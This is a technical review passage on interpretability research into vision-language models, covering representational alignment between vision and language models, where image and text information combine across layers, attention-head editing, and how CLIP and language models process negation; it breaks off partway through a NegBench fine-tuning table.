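Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared every layer of the vision model DINOv3 with every layer of the language model Qwen3-8B, using 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia and k = 10. The highest score, 0.143, was between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B.

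A score of 0.143 means that the models shared, on average, about 1.4 of 10 neighbours. With random neighbours, the expected score is k/(n − 1), or 0.0098, which is about 0.1 of 10. The score is about 15 times chance but still low. Two vision models reached 0.538, and two language models reached about 0.5.

The score comparison with two vision models is not entirely fair, as *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues, because both vision models receive exactly the same images, while a caption leaves out much of what an image shows.

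The scores also depend heavily on the captions. On two datasets with clearer captions, Herbst and colleagues found scores above 0.3 for separately trained models, higher than the agreement between CLIP's image and text encoders. CLIP is trained to place each image closer to its own caption than to others, which doesn't require images and captions to have the same neighbours.

Choosing the best pair of layers inflates the score, because the highest of many scores will be above average even if the models have nothing in common, and more layers mean more chances of a high score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for this by shuffling the captions and finding the best layer pair again, many times. They count a score as agreement only if it is above nearly all the shuffled results. After this correction, measures that compare the overall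 shape of the two spaces no longer showed vision and language models becoming more alike as the models grew, but agreement between neighbours remained significant.

However, the agreement is mostly about broad categories. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept k at 10 and increased the number of images from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

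With few images, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another car, and both models agree. With millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues instead kept k at 1% of the images as the collection grew, the score stayed stable. Herbst and colleagues used 10 neighbours out of 1,024 images, which is also about 1%, so their score of 0.143 mainly measures this broad agreement.

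Herbst and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are needed to capture the shared organisation, using DINOv2 and several language models. They reduced each layer's vectors to their leading principal components and measured the agreement again. About 100 dimensions preserved most of it, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120. With far fewer dimensions, the agreement fell sharply.

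He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used a different measure in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* and found the best match in middle to late layers. They trained a linear map to predict one model's vectors from the other's and tested it on new image-caption pairs. Removing colour from the images barely affected the predictions, but removing the objects or the background made them worse. The models therefore share information about what is in a scene, not just superficial regularities.

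Herbst and colleagues found that a model's final layer never gave the best match. This fits the results for middle-layer features, since the last layers of a separately trained model are suited to that model's own task, such as predicting the next word. CLIP, by contrast, is trained to match images with text, so the link between pictured objects and their written names can keep getting stronger up to the final layer.

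## Where image and text information combine in models that generate text

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder share no layers, so CLIP can compare an image with a sentence only after both encoders have finished. A vision-language model that generates text processes the image and the text in the same transformer. In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's image encoder first turns the image into 576 vectors. A two-layer network called the connector converts them into vectors that the language model can take as input. The language model then processes these vectors, called image tokens, together with the tokens of the user's question, and the vector at the last token determines the first word of the answer.

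In every layer of the language model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The image comes before the question, so text tokens can attend to image tokens but image tokens can't attend to the question. If the question is "What colour is the car?", the last token can get the answer by attending directly to the image tokens that show the car. Alternatively, the token "car" can collect the colour from those image tokens, and the last token can then get it from "car".

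Developers usually train such a model in two stages. They first train only the connector. In the second stage, called visual instruction tuning, they train both the connector and the language model on questions and instructions about images.

### Early experiments with blocked attention

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so blocking it between two groups of tokens tests whether the answer depends on information moving directly between them. To block attention from one token to another, researchers set that attention score to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights. The weight is then zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one.

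Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this to LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose language model has 40 layers. They used six types of question about photographs, such as whether a door is to the left or right of a bed, and kept only questions the model answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

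Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average when the block was centred on one of layers 0 to 4. For four of the six question types, blocking around layer 10 also lowered it, by about 21%. Most of the early drop came from blocking patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and most of the later drop came from blocking patches that showed those objects. Blocking the last token from attending to the question mattered mainly in the middle layers, while blocking it from attending to the image had almost no effect.

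Zhang and colleagues conclude that general information about the scene moves into the question's tokens first, followed by details of the relevant objects, and that the result then moves from those tokens to the last token. When they removed the image tokens from the last 20 layers of a related model, accuracy stayed the same and running time fell by about 40%.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) found a similar dependence in image descriptions. The descriptions still reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.4 when the generated words couldn't attend to the image, but the model failed completely when the prompt's tokens couldn't attend to it.

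### Skipping layers for the image tokens

Blocking attention doesn't show whether the language model also needs to process the image tokens themselves. In June 2026, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, separated the two questions with two interventions:

1. **Blocking.** In a chosen range of layers, no text token can attend to any image token. The image tokens still attend to each other, and the MLPs still process them.
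2. **Skipping.** Text tokens can't attend to image tokens in that range, and the image tokens' vectors also stay unchanged. The researchers copy them from the start of the range to its end.

They tested seven models, most of them on six benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. Since many questions are partly answerable without the picture, they rescaled the scores:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{s-s_{\text{no image}}}{s_{\text{intact}}-s_{\text{no image}}}.$$

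If a model scores 70% with images and 40% without, an intervention that lowers it to 67% gives a normalised score of 0.9.

Skipping the first six layers left the normalised score above 0.9 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B. The score fell to the level without an image only when about half of the network was skipped. Skipping five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA, layer 16 of 36 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2, and almost none at either end of the network.

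By contrast, skipping just a few early layers for text tokens reduced accuracy on text-only tasks to near chance. Early layers of a language model assemble words and phrases from pieces of words. Image tokens come from an encoder that has already processed the picture, and they don't seem to need this step.

Skipping layers for the image tokens also blocks attention to them in those layers, so comparing the two interventions shows what the image tokens' own processing adds. In OneVision, blocking attention in layers 6 to 12 did little harm, but skipping those layers did a lot. The model must therefore be processing the image tokens in those layers before the text tokens attend to them. In LLaVA, the two interventions began to do damage at the same depth, and Palacios and colleagues infer that image processing and the exchange with text happen together. But the same result would appear if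 LLaVA's language model hardly needed to process the image tokens.

The lack of harm in the early layers may be compatible with the 60% drop that Zhang and colleagues measured in layers 0 to 4, because they measured the probability of the correct answer, not accuracy. If that probability falls 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, the correct answer may still be the most likely one, in which case accuracy doesn't change. The early drop was also much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B model.

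### Images and captions with the same meaning

Palacios and colleagues also examined the last token's vector to see what kind of information it holds at each layer. The models classified images by choosing among ten lettered options, with the letters shuffled so that A might mean "dog" in one question and "cat" in the next. In the middle layers, up to 90% of a vector's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. In later layers, the vectors regrouped by the letter of the answer, and the share of same-category neighbours fell below 40%.

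To compare images with text, they replaced each image with a caption and checked whether the two versions of the question had the same neighbours. For each of N questions, they found the nearest neighbour among the image versions, then looked up the rank $r_i$ of that same neighbour among the caption versions. Their measure, information imbalance, is

$$\Delta_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i.$$

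With 3,000 questions, chance would produce an average rank of 1,500, which gives Δ = 1. An average rank of 150 gives Δ = 0.1. Unlike the neighbour scores for separately trained models, Δ can differ between the two directions. Captions predicted the neighbours of images better than images predicted the neighbours of captions, especially in later layers.

| | LLaVA-7B | OneVision-4B | InternVL2-8B |
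|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping five layers does most damage | around 8 | around 16 | around 12 |
| Neighbours most often share a category | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| Image and caption versions match well after tuning | 6–13 | 16–22 | 8–13 |

The three measurements roughly agree on where the middle region lies in each model, but an additional test on LLaVA-7B gave a less clear result. It used the average vector of the image tokens, instead of the last token's vector, and the average vector of the caption's tokens. Instruction tuning lowered the imbalance between middle layers from 0.47 to 0.33, but between late layers it was 0.13 before tuning and 0.14 afterwards. Tuning therefore changed the middle layers most, although the image tokens matched captions best in the late layers.

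### Training only the middle layers

If images and text combine in the middle layers of the language model, training only those layers should be enough for visual instruction tuning. Palacios and colleagues repeated this tuning on two models, once training only the middle layers and once training only the others, and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks.

| Layers trained | Score relative to full training (%) | Training time relative to full training (%) |
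|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, layers 6–16 | 98.9 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-7B, all other layers | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| OneVision-4B, layers 8–25 | 100.4 | 75.7 |
| OneVision-4B, all other layers | 98.0 | 79.0 |

Training the middle layers worked better in both models, and the advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks that are hard to answer without the image (a rank correlation of about 0.5). But training the outer layers of OneVision also recovered 98% of the score, so the middle layers are the best place to train but not the only one that works. In LLaVA, training the outer layers also lowered scores on text-only tests to 91.7% of the fully trained model's, so some of its loss on image questions may come from damage to its general language ability.

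The result also held for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which has a different design. It takes in image information through separate cross-attention layers placed between the ordinary ones, rather than inserting image tokens into the text. The language model's own weights stay fixed during training on images. With only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, the model reached 103.5% of its normal score, compared with 39.5% when only the other cross-attention layers were active.

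### Removing the image at one layer

Two other studies also place most of the exchange between image and text in roughly the first half of the network. *V-SEAM* (2025) finds that two models align images with text in layers 6 to 15 and then rely mainly on the question. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, set the vectors of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time in seven models. Accuracy fell sharply at certain early layers but hardly changed after about layers 18 to 20.

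Song and colleagues found that in several models, including LLaVA-1.5, accuracy dropped again when they zeroed the image tokens at a late layer, such as layer 29. They call this late use of the image tokens a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL showed no such drop.

A simpler possible explanation for a drop at layer 29 alone would be that the zeros themselves disturb that layer, perhaps because it never receives such vectors in normal use. If LLaVA needed to use the image again at layer 29, zeroing the vectors at layer 28 should do similar damage, because a vector zeroed there normally carries no image information into layer 29 either.

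### The work of many heads

Blocking whole layers doesn't show which attention heads move the information. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) prompted ten models to name the main object in a photograph and ablated one head at a time. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score.

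They therefore ablated many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear model:

$$\hat\pi(x)=b+\sum_h\theta_h x_h.$$

Here $\hat\pi(x)$ is the predicted score of the answer, $b$ is a constant, $x_h$ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and $\theta_h$ is the head's estimated contribution. The model explained more than 77% of the variance on average in all ten networks. The important heads were in the middle and late layers, and they weren't always the ones that attended most to the image.

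A small set of heads was enough to restore most of the answer's score, but many more had to be removed to destroy it, which suggests that other heads carry the same information. The difference between these two numbers of heads grew with model size.

### Scoring heads against the output vocabulary

*Head Pursuit* starts from a concept instead and looks for the heads that write about it. A language model chooses its next word by comparing its final vector with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The method uses these vocabulary vectors as labels, much as TextSpan uses CLIP's text vectors. To find heads for colour in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it works as follows:

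1. Collect the vocabulary vectors $d_j$ for a list of colour words.
2. For each image, average a head's output over the image tokens. This gives n vectors, one per image.
3. Run orthogonal matching pursuit, as for CLIP's neurons, but with one shared list of words for all images. Each round picks the word with the largest total match, $\sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i\cdot d_j|$, where $r_i$ is the part of image i's vector that the words chosen so far don't capture.
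4. Stop after a set number of rounds, typically 50. The head's score is the share of its variance that the colour words explain.

The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the highest-scoring heads by −1, which reverses their contribution, or by 5, which strengthens it. Both edits also change the input to later layers. The researchers compared each edit with the same edit applied to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

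The next table shows how often photo captions contained words for each concept, scaled so that the unedited model is 1. Eight heads are about 0.8% of the total. The random results are medians.

| Concept | 8 selected heads reversed | 16 selected heads reversed | 16 random heads reversed | 8 selected heads × 5 | 8 random heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
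| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 4.13 | 1.00 |
| Quantity | 0.84 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Reversing eight heads was enough for colours and sentiments, while quantity needed 16. The captions otherwise stayed close to the originals. For example, a dachshund in a "pink sweater" became a dachshund in a "sweater". In all these tests, the captions' similarity to human captions was at least 83% of the unedited model's.

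These edits show control over the model's words, but not necessarily over what it recognises. When the researchers strengthened 16 quantity heads, the model wrote more number words but didn't necessarily count better. For the same photograph, its caption changed from one about two women walking dogs to one about three people walking two dogs.

For image classification, the method used the class names as its word list. The scores below are relative to the unedited model, with the median for random heads in brackets.

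| Dataset | 8 heads reversed | 16 heads reversed | 32 heads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.01 (0.95) | 0.01 (0.93) | 0.03 (0.88) |
| Handwritten digits | 0.69 (1.00) | 0.28 (1.00) | 0.12 (0.99) |
| Satellite images | 0.79 (0.92) | 0.64 (0.88) | 0.42 (0.74) |
| Textures | 1.01 (0.99) | 0.94 (0.99) | 0.58 (0.96) |

Editing eight heads destroyed traffic-sign recognition but had no effect on textures. The claim that editing 1% of the heads controls a concept therefore holds only for some concepts.

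The controls gave weaker support in two newer models. Reversing 32 random heads cut traffic-sign accuracy to 0.41 of its normal value in Gemma3-12B and 0.38 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Gemma3's captions, it also cut colour words to 0.27 of their normal level, compared with 1.06 for the selected heads, because the random edits ruined the captions as a whole. With eight heads, the selected ones again had a much larger effect on colour words (0.33, compared with 1.07 for random heads).

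### Does blocking show what a model uses?

A model may have a second route that takes over when researchers block the first. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* with causal tracing, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. They took two images that require different answers to the same question, such as a circle and a square. While the model processed the circle, they replaced the question tokens' vectors in every layer with those from the run on the square. If the model then answers "square", the answer reached the last token from the question tokens, whereas "circle" means it came from the image tokens.

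They compared the results with those of blocked attention. "Natural" images here are mostly photographs.

| Task | Answers that follow the question's tokens (%) | Accuracy change when the last token can't read the image (points) | Accuracy change when the question can't read the image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a shape | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object, natural images | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
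| Relation between two shapes | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation between two objects, natural images | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of a shape | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position of an object, natural images | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When naming an object, the model almost always took the answer directly from the image tokens, but blocking attention along this route did not reduce accuracy. Salazar and colleagues then replaced the image with noise and inserted the question tokens' vectors from the normal run. The model still named every shape and 81.9% of the objects in natural images. The question tokens therefore also held the answer, but the model used them for it only when the direct route was unavailable. The blocking experiment alone would have wrongly suggested that the direct route plays no part.

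The wording of the task also matters. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object naming shifted partly to the question's tokens. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used offer a choice between two answers, which may be one reason they found so little direct reading from the image.

Blocking can also make a route look more important than it is. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image tokens lowered accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. But causal tracing indicated that LLaVA, too, normally gets the shape directly from the image tokens. The block may have disrupted the model by giving the question's tokens vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Kim and colleagues try to reduce this problem by replacing the image's contribution to a head with an average instead of zero.

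Causal tracing could also have missed a role for the question's tokens, because the two images in a pair differ only in shape, not in colour or position. If these tokens help the last token find the shape by carrying its location, they carry the same location in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing, while blocking removes their help.

Palacios and colleagues blocked all text tokens, including the last one, from the image at once, so the model couldn't switch from one route to the other within the blocked layers. Image information could still reach the text tokens in other layers. The small losses from blocking early layers therefore show that the model can work without an early exchange, though one may still take place. The large losses from blocking middle layers are better evidence of where the model needs the image, because the unblocked layers couldn't compensate.

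## How the word "no" moves through CLIP's text encoder

Causal tracing can also show how one word affects the final sentence vector in CLIP's text encoder. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) uses it to follow the word "no". This word reverses what a sentence claims about an image, but CLIP has few chances to learn negation in training because captions usually mention what a picture shows. Negation can be important, for example when a doctor searches for X-rays with "no pleural effusion" and does not want pictures of fluid around the lungs.

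### The existence test

The sentences come from *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for vision-language models. The researchers started with questions such as "How many animals are shown?" that people had already answered about photographs. If the answer was 0, the correct caption was "There are no animals shown" and the false one, called the foil, was "There are animals shown". If the answer was one or more, the sentence with "no" was the foil. Three people checked each of the 534 items, and the researchers kept the 505 for which at least two agreed that only the caption fitted the image.

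A model passes an item if it gives the caption a higher score than the foil, so guessing yields 50%. CLIP scored 66.9%. GPT-1 and GPT-2, which were given no images and picked the more probable sentence, scored 61.8% and 58.0%. But a version of the vision-language model ViLBERT trained on twelve tasks reached 95.6%, so the test is largely solvable.

Quantmeyer and colleagues needed both sentences to have the same number of tokens, so they added "some" to plural sentences without "no", changing "There are giraffes" to "There are some giraffes". They dropped 15 items with a different structure, which left 490. CLIP's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 0.691 to 0.686.

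They then sorted the items by the difference d between the caption's score and the foil's score. CLIP's scores are cosine similarities multiplied by about 100, so d = 1 is a difference of about 0.01 in cosine similarity.

| Correct sentence | Clearly right (d > 1) | Close (−1 < d ≤ 1) | Clearly wrong (d ≤ −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "no" | 72 | 150 | 28 |
| Without "no" | 81 | 145 | 14 |

CLIP barely distinguished the two sentences in 295 of the 490 items. The main tracing results use only the 153 items that CLIP got clearly right.

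### Copying one vector at a time

For a picture that shows giraffes, the tracing works as follows:

1. Run the text encoder on "There are no giraffes" and record the vector at every layer and token.
2. Run it on "There are some giraffes", but at one layer and one token, insert the recorded vector from the other sentence.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the resulting text vector with the image.
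4. Repeat this for every combination of layer and token.

If $S$ is the normal score of the sentence with "some" and $S^{*}$ is its score after the insertion, the effect of layer l at position p is

$$\text{CTE}(l,p)=\frac{S-S^{*}}{d}.$$

Suppose the sentence with "some" scores 28 and the sentence with "no" scores 25, so d = 3. If inserting one vector lowers the 28 to 26.5, the effect is 1.5/3 = 0.5, meaning that vector accounts for half of the difference between the two scores. When the picture shows no giraffes, the sentence with "no" is correct, and the formula measures how much the insertion raises the score of the sentence with "some".

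Some of the results follow from the design of the test. The two sentences differ in only one word, so inserting the vector for "no" before the first layer turns one sentence into the other and gives an effect of 1. Inserting the final vector of the end marker also gives 1, because that vector represents the whole sentence. Tokens before "no" have no effect, since they can't attend to it. The other results show when the information leaves the word "no" and which tokens it passes through before reaching the end marker.

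### From "no" to the end marker

In this experiment, layer 0 is the input to the first of the 12 transformer layers. These are the results for the pictures that show the object:

| Layers | Where inserting a vector has an effect |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Almost only at the word "no" |
| 4–7 | Mainly at the full stop and the end marker, about equally |
| 8–12 | Mainly at the end marker |

The effect at "no" drops sharply at layer 4. In the middle layers, no single position restores more than 60% of the difference, and Quantmeyer and colleagues conclude that CLIP combines information from several positions there. If the full stop and the end marker both hold information about "no", inserting only one of their vectors leaves the other still encoding "some" for later layers to use. Inserting both at once would test this directly, and the researchers list such combined insertions as future work.

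When the correct sentence contains "no", the first token of the noun also has an effect, which is strongest in the middle layers. Quantmeyer and colleagues suggest that CLIP has to search the whole image to confirm that something is absent, and that a stronger representation of the noun may help. They call this explanation speculative. However, the text encoder processes "There are no people" the same way whether or not the picture shows people, so the difference must come from which nouns occur in each half of the test, or from comparing the changed text vectors with different kinds of image.

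The path may not be specific to negation either, because information about any word must travel from that word to the end marker to affect the output. Repeating the experiment with pairs such as "two giraffes" and "some giraffes" would show whether information about numbers takes the same route. Quantmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to interpret how localised the effect is without results from other tasks.

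### Heads that attend to "no"

Attention heads must move the information, so Quantmeyer and colleagues looked for heads that attend more to "no" than to "some" in the same position. For each head and each pair of sentences, they took every later token's attention to "no", subtracted its attention to "some", and kept the largest difference. If the full stop's attention weight is 0.5 on "no" and 0.1 on "some", the difference is 0.4.

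Only 8% of the heads had an average difference above 0.1, and most of those were in the early layers. The strongest was head 2 of layer 4, where the full stop attends to "no". This fits the tracing results well, since in layer 4 the effect moves from "no" to the end of the sentence.

The results were similar for a second set of 554 ordinary sentences with "no", such as "Medical organizations recommend no alcohol during pregnancy for this reason", and copies with "some" in place of "no". The heads that attended to "no" were again mostly in layers 1 to 4. Head 2 of layer 4 was among the strongest, although head 1 of layer 2 ranked first.

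How strongly these heads attend to "no" does not predict whether CLIP answers correctly. For every head with a difference above 0.1, the correlation with d was between -0.2 and 0.2, and the pattern was much the same for right and wrong answers. This is partly expected, because a sentence produces the same attention weights whichever image it is paired with. CLIP can therefore pass "no" along in the usual way and still choose the wrong sentence.

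The attention weights also don't show that CLIP needs these heads. To test this, one could ablate head 2 of layer 4 and measure how much closer the scores for "no" and "some" become.

### Large objects are easier

CLIP may fail the existence test because it misses the object, not because it misunderstands "no". Quantmeyer and colleagues used CLIPSeg, a segmentation model built on CLIP, to measure the object's size in the pictures that show it. Larger objects tended to have higher values of d, with a correlation of 0.32. Accuracy was 0.85 on the 57% of items where the object covered at least a tenth of the picture.

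They take this as a reason to doubt that the test measures only linguistic understanding, though they note that none of their correlations is high. The 0.85 is also not directly comparable with the 0.686 for the whole test, because the correct sentence for every picture that shows the object is the one without "no". A model that always rejected "no" would therefore score 100% on this half. CLIPSeg may also have underestimated the size of objects that CLIP has trouble recognising.

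Sentence length matters less. Two long sentences that differ in one word have more similar vectors than two short ones, which tends to make d smaller, but keeping only short sentences did not noticeably raise accuracy.

A later experiment separates the two sources of error more clearly. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, never ask CLIP to interpret "no". They measure how strongly the image matches the object's name, call this value e, and compare it with a fixed reference value c. The sentence that affirms the object gets the score e, and the sentence that denies it gets

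$$2c-e.$$

If c is 0.24 and the image matches "giraffe" at 0.28, the sentence with "no" scores 0.20, which is lower than the match. If the match is only 0.21, the sentence with "no" scores 0.27, which is higher. The rule therefore selects "no" whenever the match is below the reference c.

| Method | Accuracy on the existence test (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP reads the whole sentence | 69.3 |
| CLIP looks for the object, a rule handles "no" | 77.6 |
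| An object detector looks for the object, a rule handles "no" | 82.2 |

The rule raised the score by about 8 points with the same CLIP encoders (95% confidence interval 3 to 13). Some of this gain may come from searching separate sections of the image for the object, which helps with small objects, rather than from handling "no" better. Using a detector instead of CLIP to find the object added almost 5 points, so recognising objects and interpreting "no" both seem to limit CLIP's score.

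### Tracing something CLIP does unreliably

Researchers developed causal tracing for tasks that language models perform reliably, such as recalling well-known facts. Quantmeyer and colleagues warn that it may not suit negation in CLIP, because the method measures how much of an effect a vector restores, and there is often hardly any effect to restore.

Dividing by d makes it hard to compare CLIP's successes with its failures, which researchers would need to do to explain why CLIP sometimes gets negation right. If d is 0.2 and an insertion changes the score by 0.5, the vector "restores" 250% of the difference. If d is negative, the same change gives a negative percentage.

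Restricting the analysis to clearly correct answers avoids dividing by tiny numbers, but some of those answers may be correct by luck. CLIP was clearly wrong on 42 items. If some images strongly favour one of the two sentences for irrelevant reasons, we would expect about as many lucky successes as failures. In that case, around 42 of the 153 traced items, more than a quarter, would not be evidence that CLIP understands negation.

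The tracing results are therefore better evidence of where CLIP carries the difference between "no" and "some" than of how it produces a correct answer.

### Training one layer at a time

Other experiments on CLIP also point to the early layers. In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) fine-tuned the text encoder of ViT-B/32 one layer at a time, together with the final projection into the joint space. In the CC-Neg test, the model must prefer a true caption to a version that says an object in the picture is absent. In NegRefCOCOg, it must match a negated description with the right image. Training an early layer gave clearly higher accuracy on both tests than training a late one.

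Xu suggests that a model has to work out which word "no" applies to, and that early layers are better at representing grammar. Another possible, simpler reason is that changing an early layer affects the input of every later layer. The change can therefore alter the output in more ways, even if that layer had no special role in negation before the change.

Training several layers together made the difference much smaller:

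| Layers trained | CC-Neg (%) | NegRefCOCOg (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 99.56 | 62.95 |
| 1–6 | 99.60 | 64.55 |
| All 12 | 99.47 | 63.18 |

NegRefCOCOg has only 440 items, so the advantage of training six layers instead of twelve amounts to six items.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe at layer 4 distinguished captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy in every CLIP model tested, which shows that information about negation is available by that layer. The paper also tests steering along a negation direction. *Not Just What's There* (2026) builds on the early-layer finding by adding a module to CLIP that reads the outputs of the text encoder's first three layers.

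### Negation in text-only language models

GPT-2 Small is a useful comparison because it has 12 layers, like CLIP's text encoder, but learned only from text. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences with and without negation. For each pair, they measured how much the negation changed the probability of a target word t:

$$\text{NES}=\log P(t\mid\text{affirmative})-\log P(t\mid\text{negated}).$$

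They then inserted vectors from the affirmative sentence into the encoder's run on the negated sentence. The effect was strongest around layers 4 and 5, and the most influential heads were mainly in layers 4 to 6. Ablating these heads raised the score on held-out sentences about abilities for all five forms of negation tested, including "cannot" and "never". Ablating random heads had little effect.

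It is less clear what the score means. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive value as a failure, and by this standard GPT-2 failed on 100% of the sentences about capital cities and 25% of those about vehicles. But if the target is "Paris", a model that understands negation should also get a positive value, because it should find "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is". The experiment is therefore better evidence that these heads affect how GPT-2 responds to negation than that they help it respond correctly.

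The effect also did not carry over well to other text. On 360 pairs of more natural sentences, ablating the same heads slightly lowered the average score, from 0.762 to 0.755, instead of raising it.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied larger models with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six models of about 7 billion parameters correctly answered 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation, but only 45% to 58% of those with it.

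Still, adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction for at least 95% of the prompt pairs in every model. For example, a model might score "frog" 5 points above "dog" without "not" and only 1 point above it with "not", which is still the wrong answer but closer to the right one.

Zhou and colleagues traced the process mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

1. By about layer 4, the vector at the negated word, such as "amphibian", shows almost perfectly whether "not" came before it.
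2. Around layer 14, attention moves information about the whole phrase to the last token. Blocking attention there sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts.
3. Later MLPs raise the scores of words that fit the negated phrase.

Comparing the middle layers' attention outputs with Llama's vocabulary shows which words those outputs favour. For "not gas", they favoured "solid". In more than 80% of the examples, a separate language model found at least one favoured word related to the negated phrase. This standard is lenient, because the separate model could choose from the top ten words in each of nine layers. By the same standard, the outputs suppressed words related to the original concept in only a little over 30% of the examples. Llama therefore seems to build a representation of the negated phrase, such as "not gas", more often than it merely suppresses the original concept.

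| Model | Layers | Where the information about negation moves on |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder | 12 | From "no" to the end of the sentence at layer 4 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | Most influential heads in layers 4–6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | From the negated word to the last token around layer 14 |

In all three models, the important step comes about a third to half of the way through the network. Llama first combines "not" with the word it negates and then passes the result on. CLIP seems instead to send "no" mostly straight to the full stop and the end marker, where it could still combine it with the noun later. If CLIP worked like Llama, inserting the vector at "giraffes" should restore much of the difference between the sentences, but it restored little for pictures that show the object.

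The language models' wrong answers came largely from attention in later layers, which favoured words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". Zhou and colleagues restricted this attention so that each token could attend only to itself and the start of the text. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These figures are somewhat high because the restriction began at whichever layer gave each model the best results on the same prompts.

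The same intervention could test whether attention in the last few layers lowers CLIP's accuracy on the existence test. The end marker holds most of the information about "no" from layer 8 on, so restricting its attention in those last layers should leave that information in place. If accuracy rose, the late heads would be contributing to the failure. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) instead places the failure after the text encoder, in the similarity score that compares the finished text and image vectors.

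## Steering and retraining CLIP to respect negation

CLIP's text encoder passes information about the word "no" to the end of the sentence, but a search for a kitchen with no toaster can still rank kitchens with toasters higher. Researchers have tried to correct this by fine-tuning CLIP on negated captions, editing its internal vectors while it runs, and adding a module that adjusts its scores. Most measure their success on NegBench, a benchmark that has flaws.

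### NegBench and its training data

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark built from photographs, videos and medical images. Its retrieval task adds a negation, such as "There is no x in the image", to an ordinary caption, and a language model rephrases the result. CLIP must then find the matching picture among 5,000 COCO photographs. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 ranked the right picture in its top five for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones.

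In the multiple-choice task, CLIP picks one of four captions for an image. It chose correctly 39.2% of the time on COCO, where guessing gives 25%. On a second set of photographs, it scored 82% when the right caption only affirmed something and 3% when that caption only denied something.

A score so far below chance requires a systematic error. If a photograph shows a dog but no cat, the correct caption is "This image does not include a cat". A model that ignores "not" will instead choose "This image does not include a dog", because that caption names something in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. Larger encoders, up to ViT-H/14, did no better.

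They suspected that CLIP had seen too few negated captions, and made more from the 10 million captioned images of CC12M:

1. A language model lists the objects that a caption mentions and suggests others that would fit the scene but are absent.
2. An object detector checks that the mentioned objects are in the image and the suggested ones are not.
3. The language model writes three new captions that deny the absent objects.
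4. For a second dataset, it writes one true caption and three false ones per image, as in the multiple-choice task.

The next table shows the effect of fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/32 on these captions. Recall is the share of captions whose correct image ranks in the top five.

| Fine-tuning data | Recall, ordinary captions (%) | Recall, negated captions (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
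| Original CC12M captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
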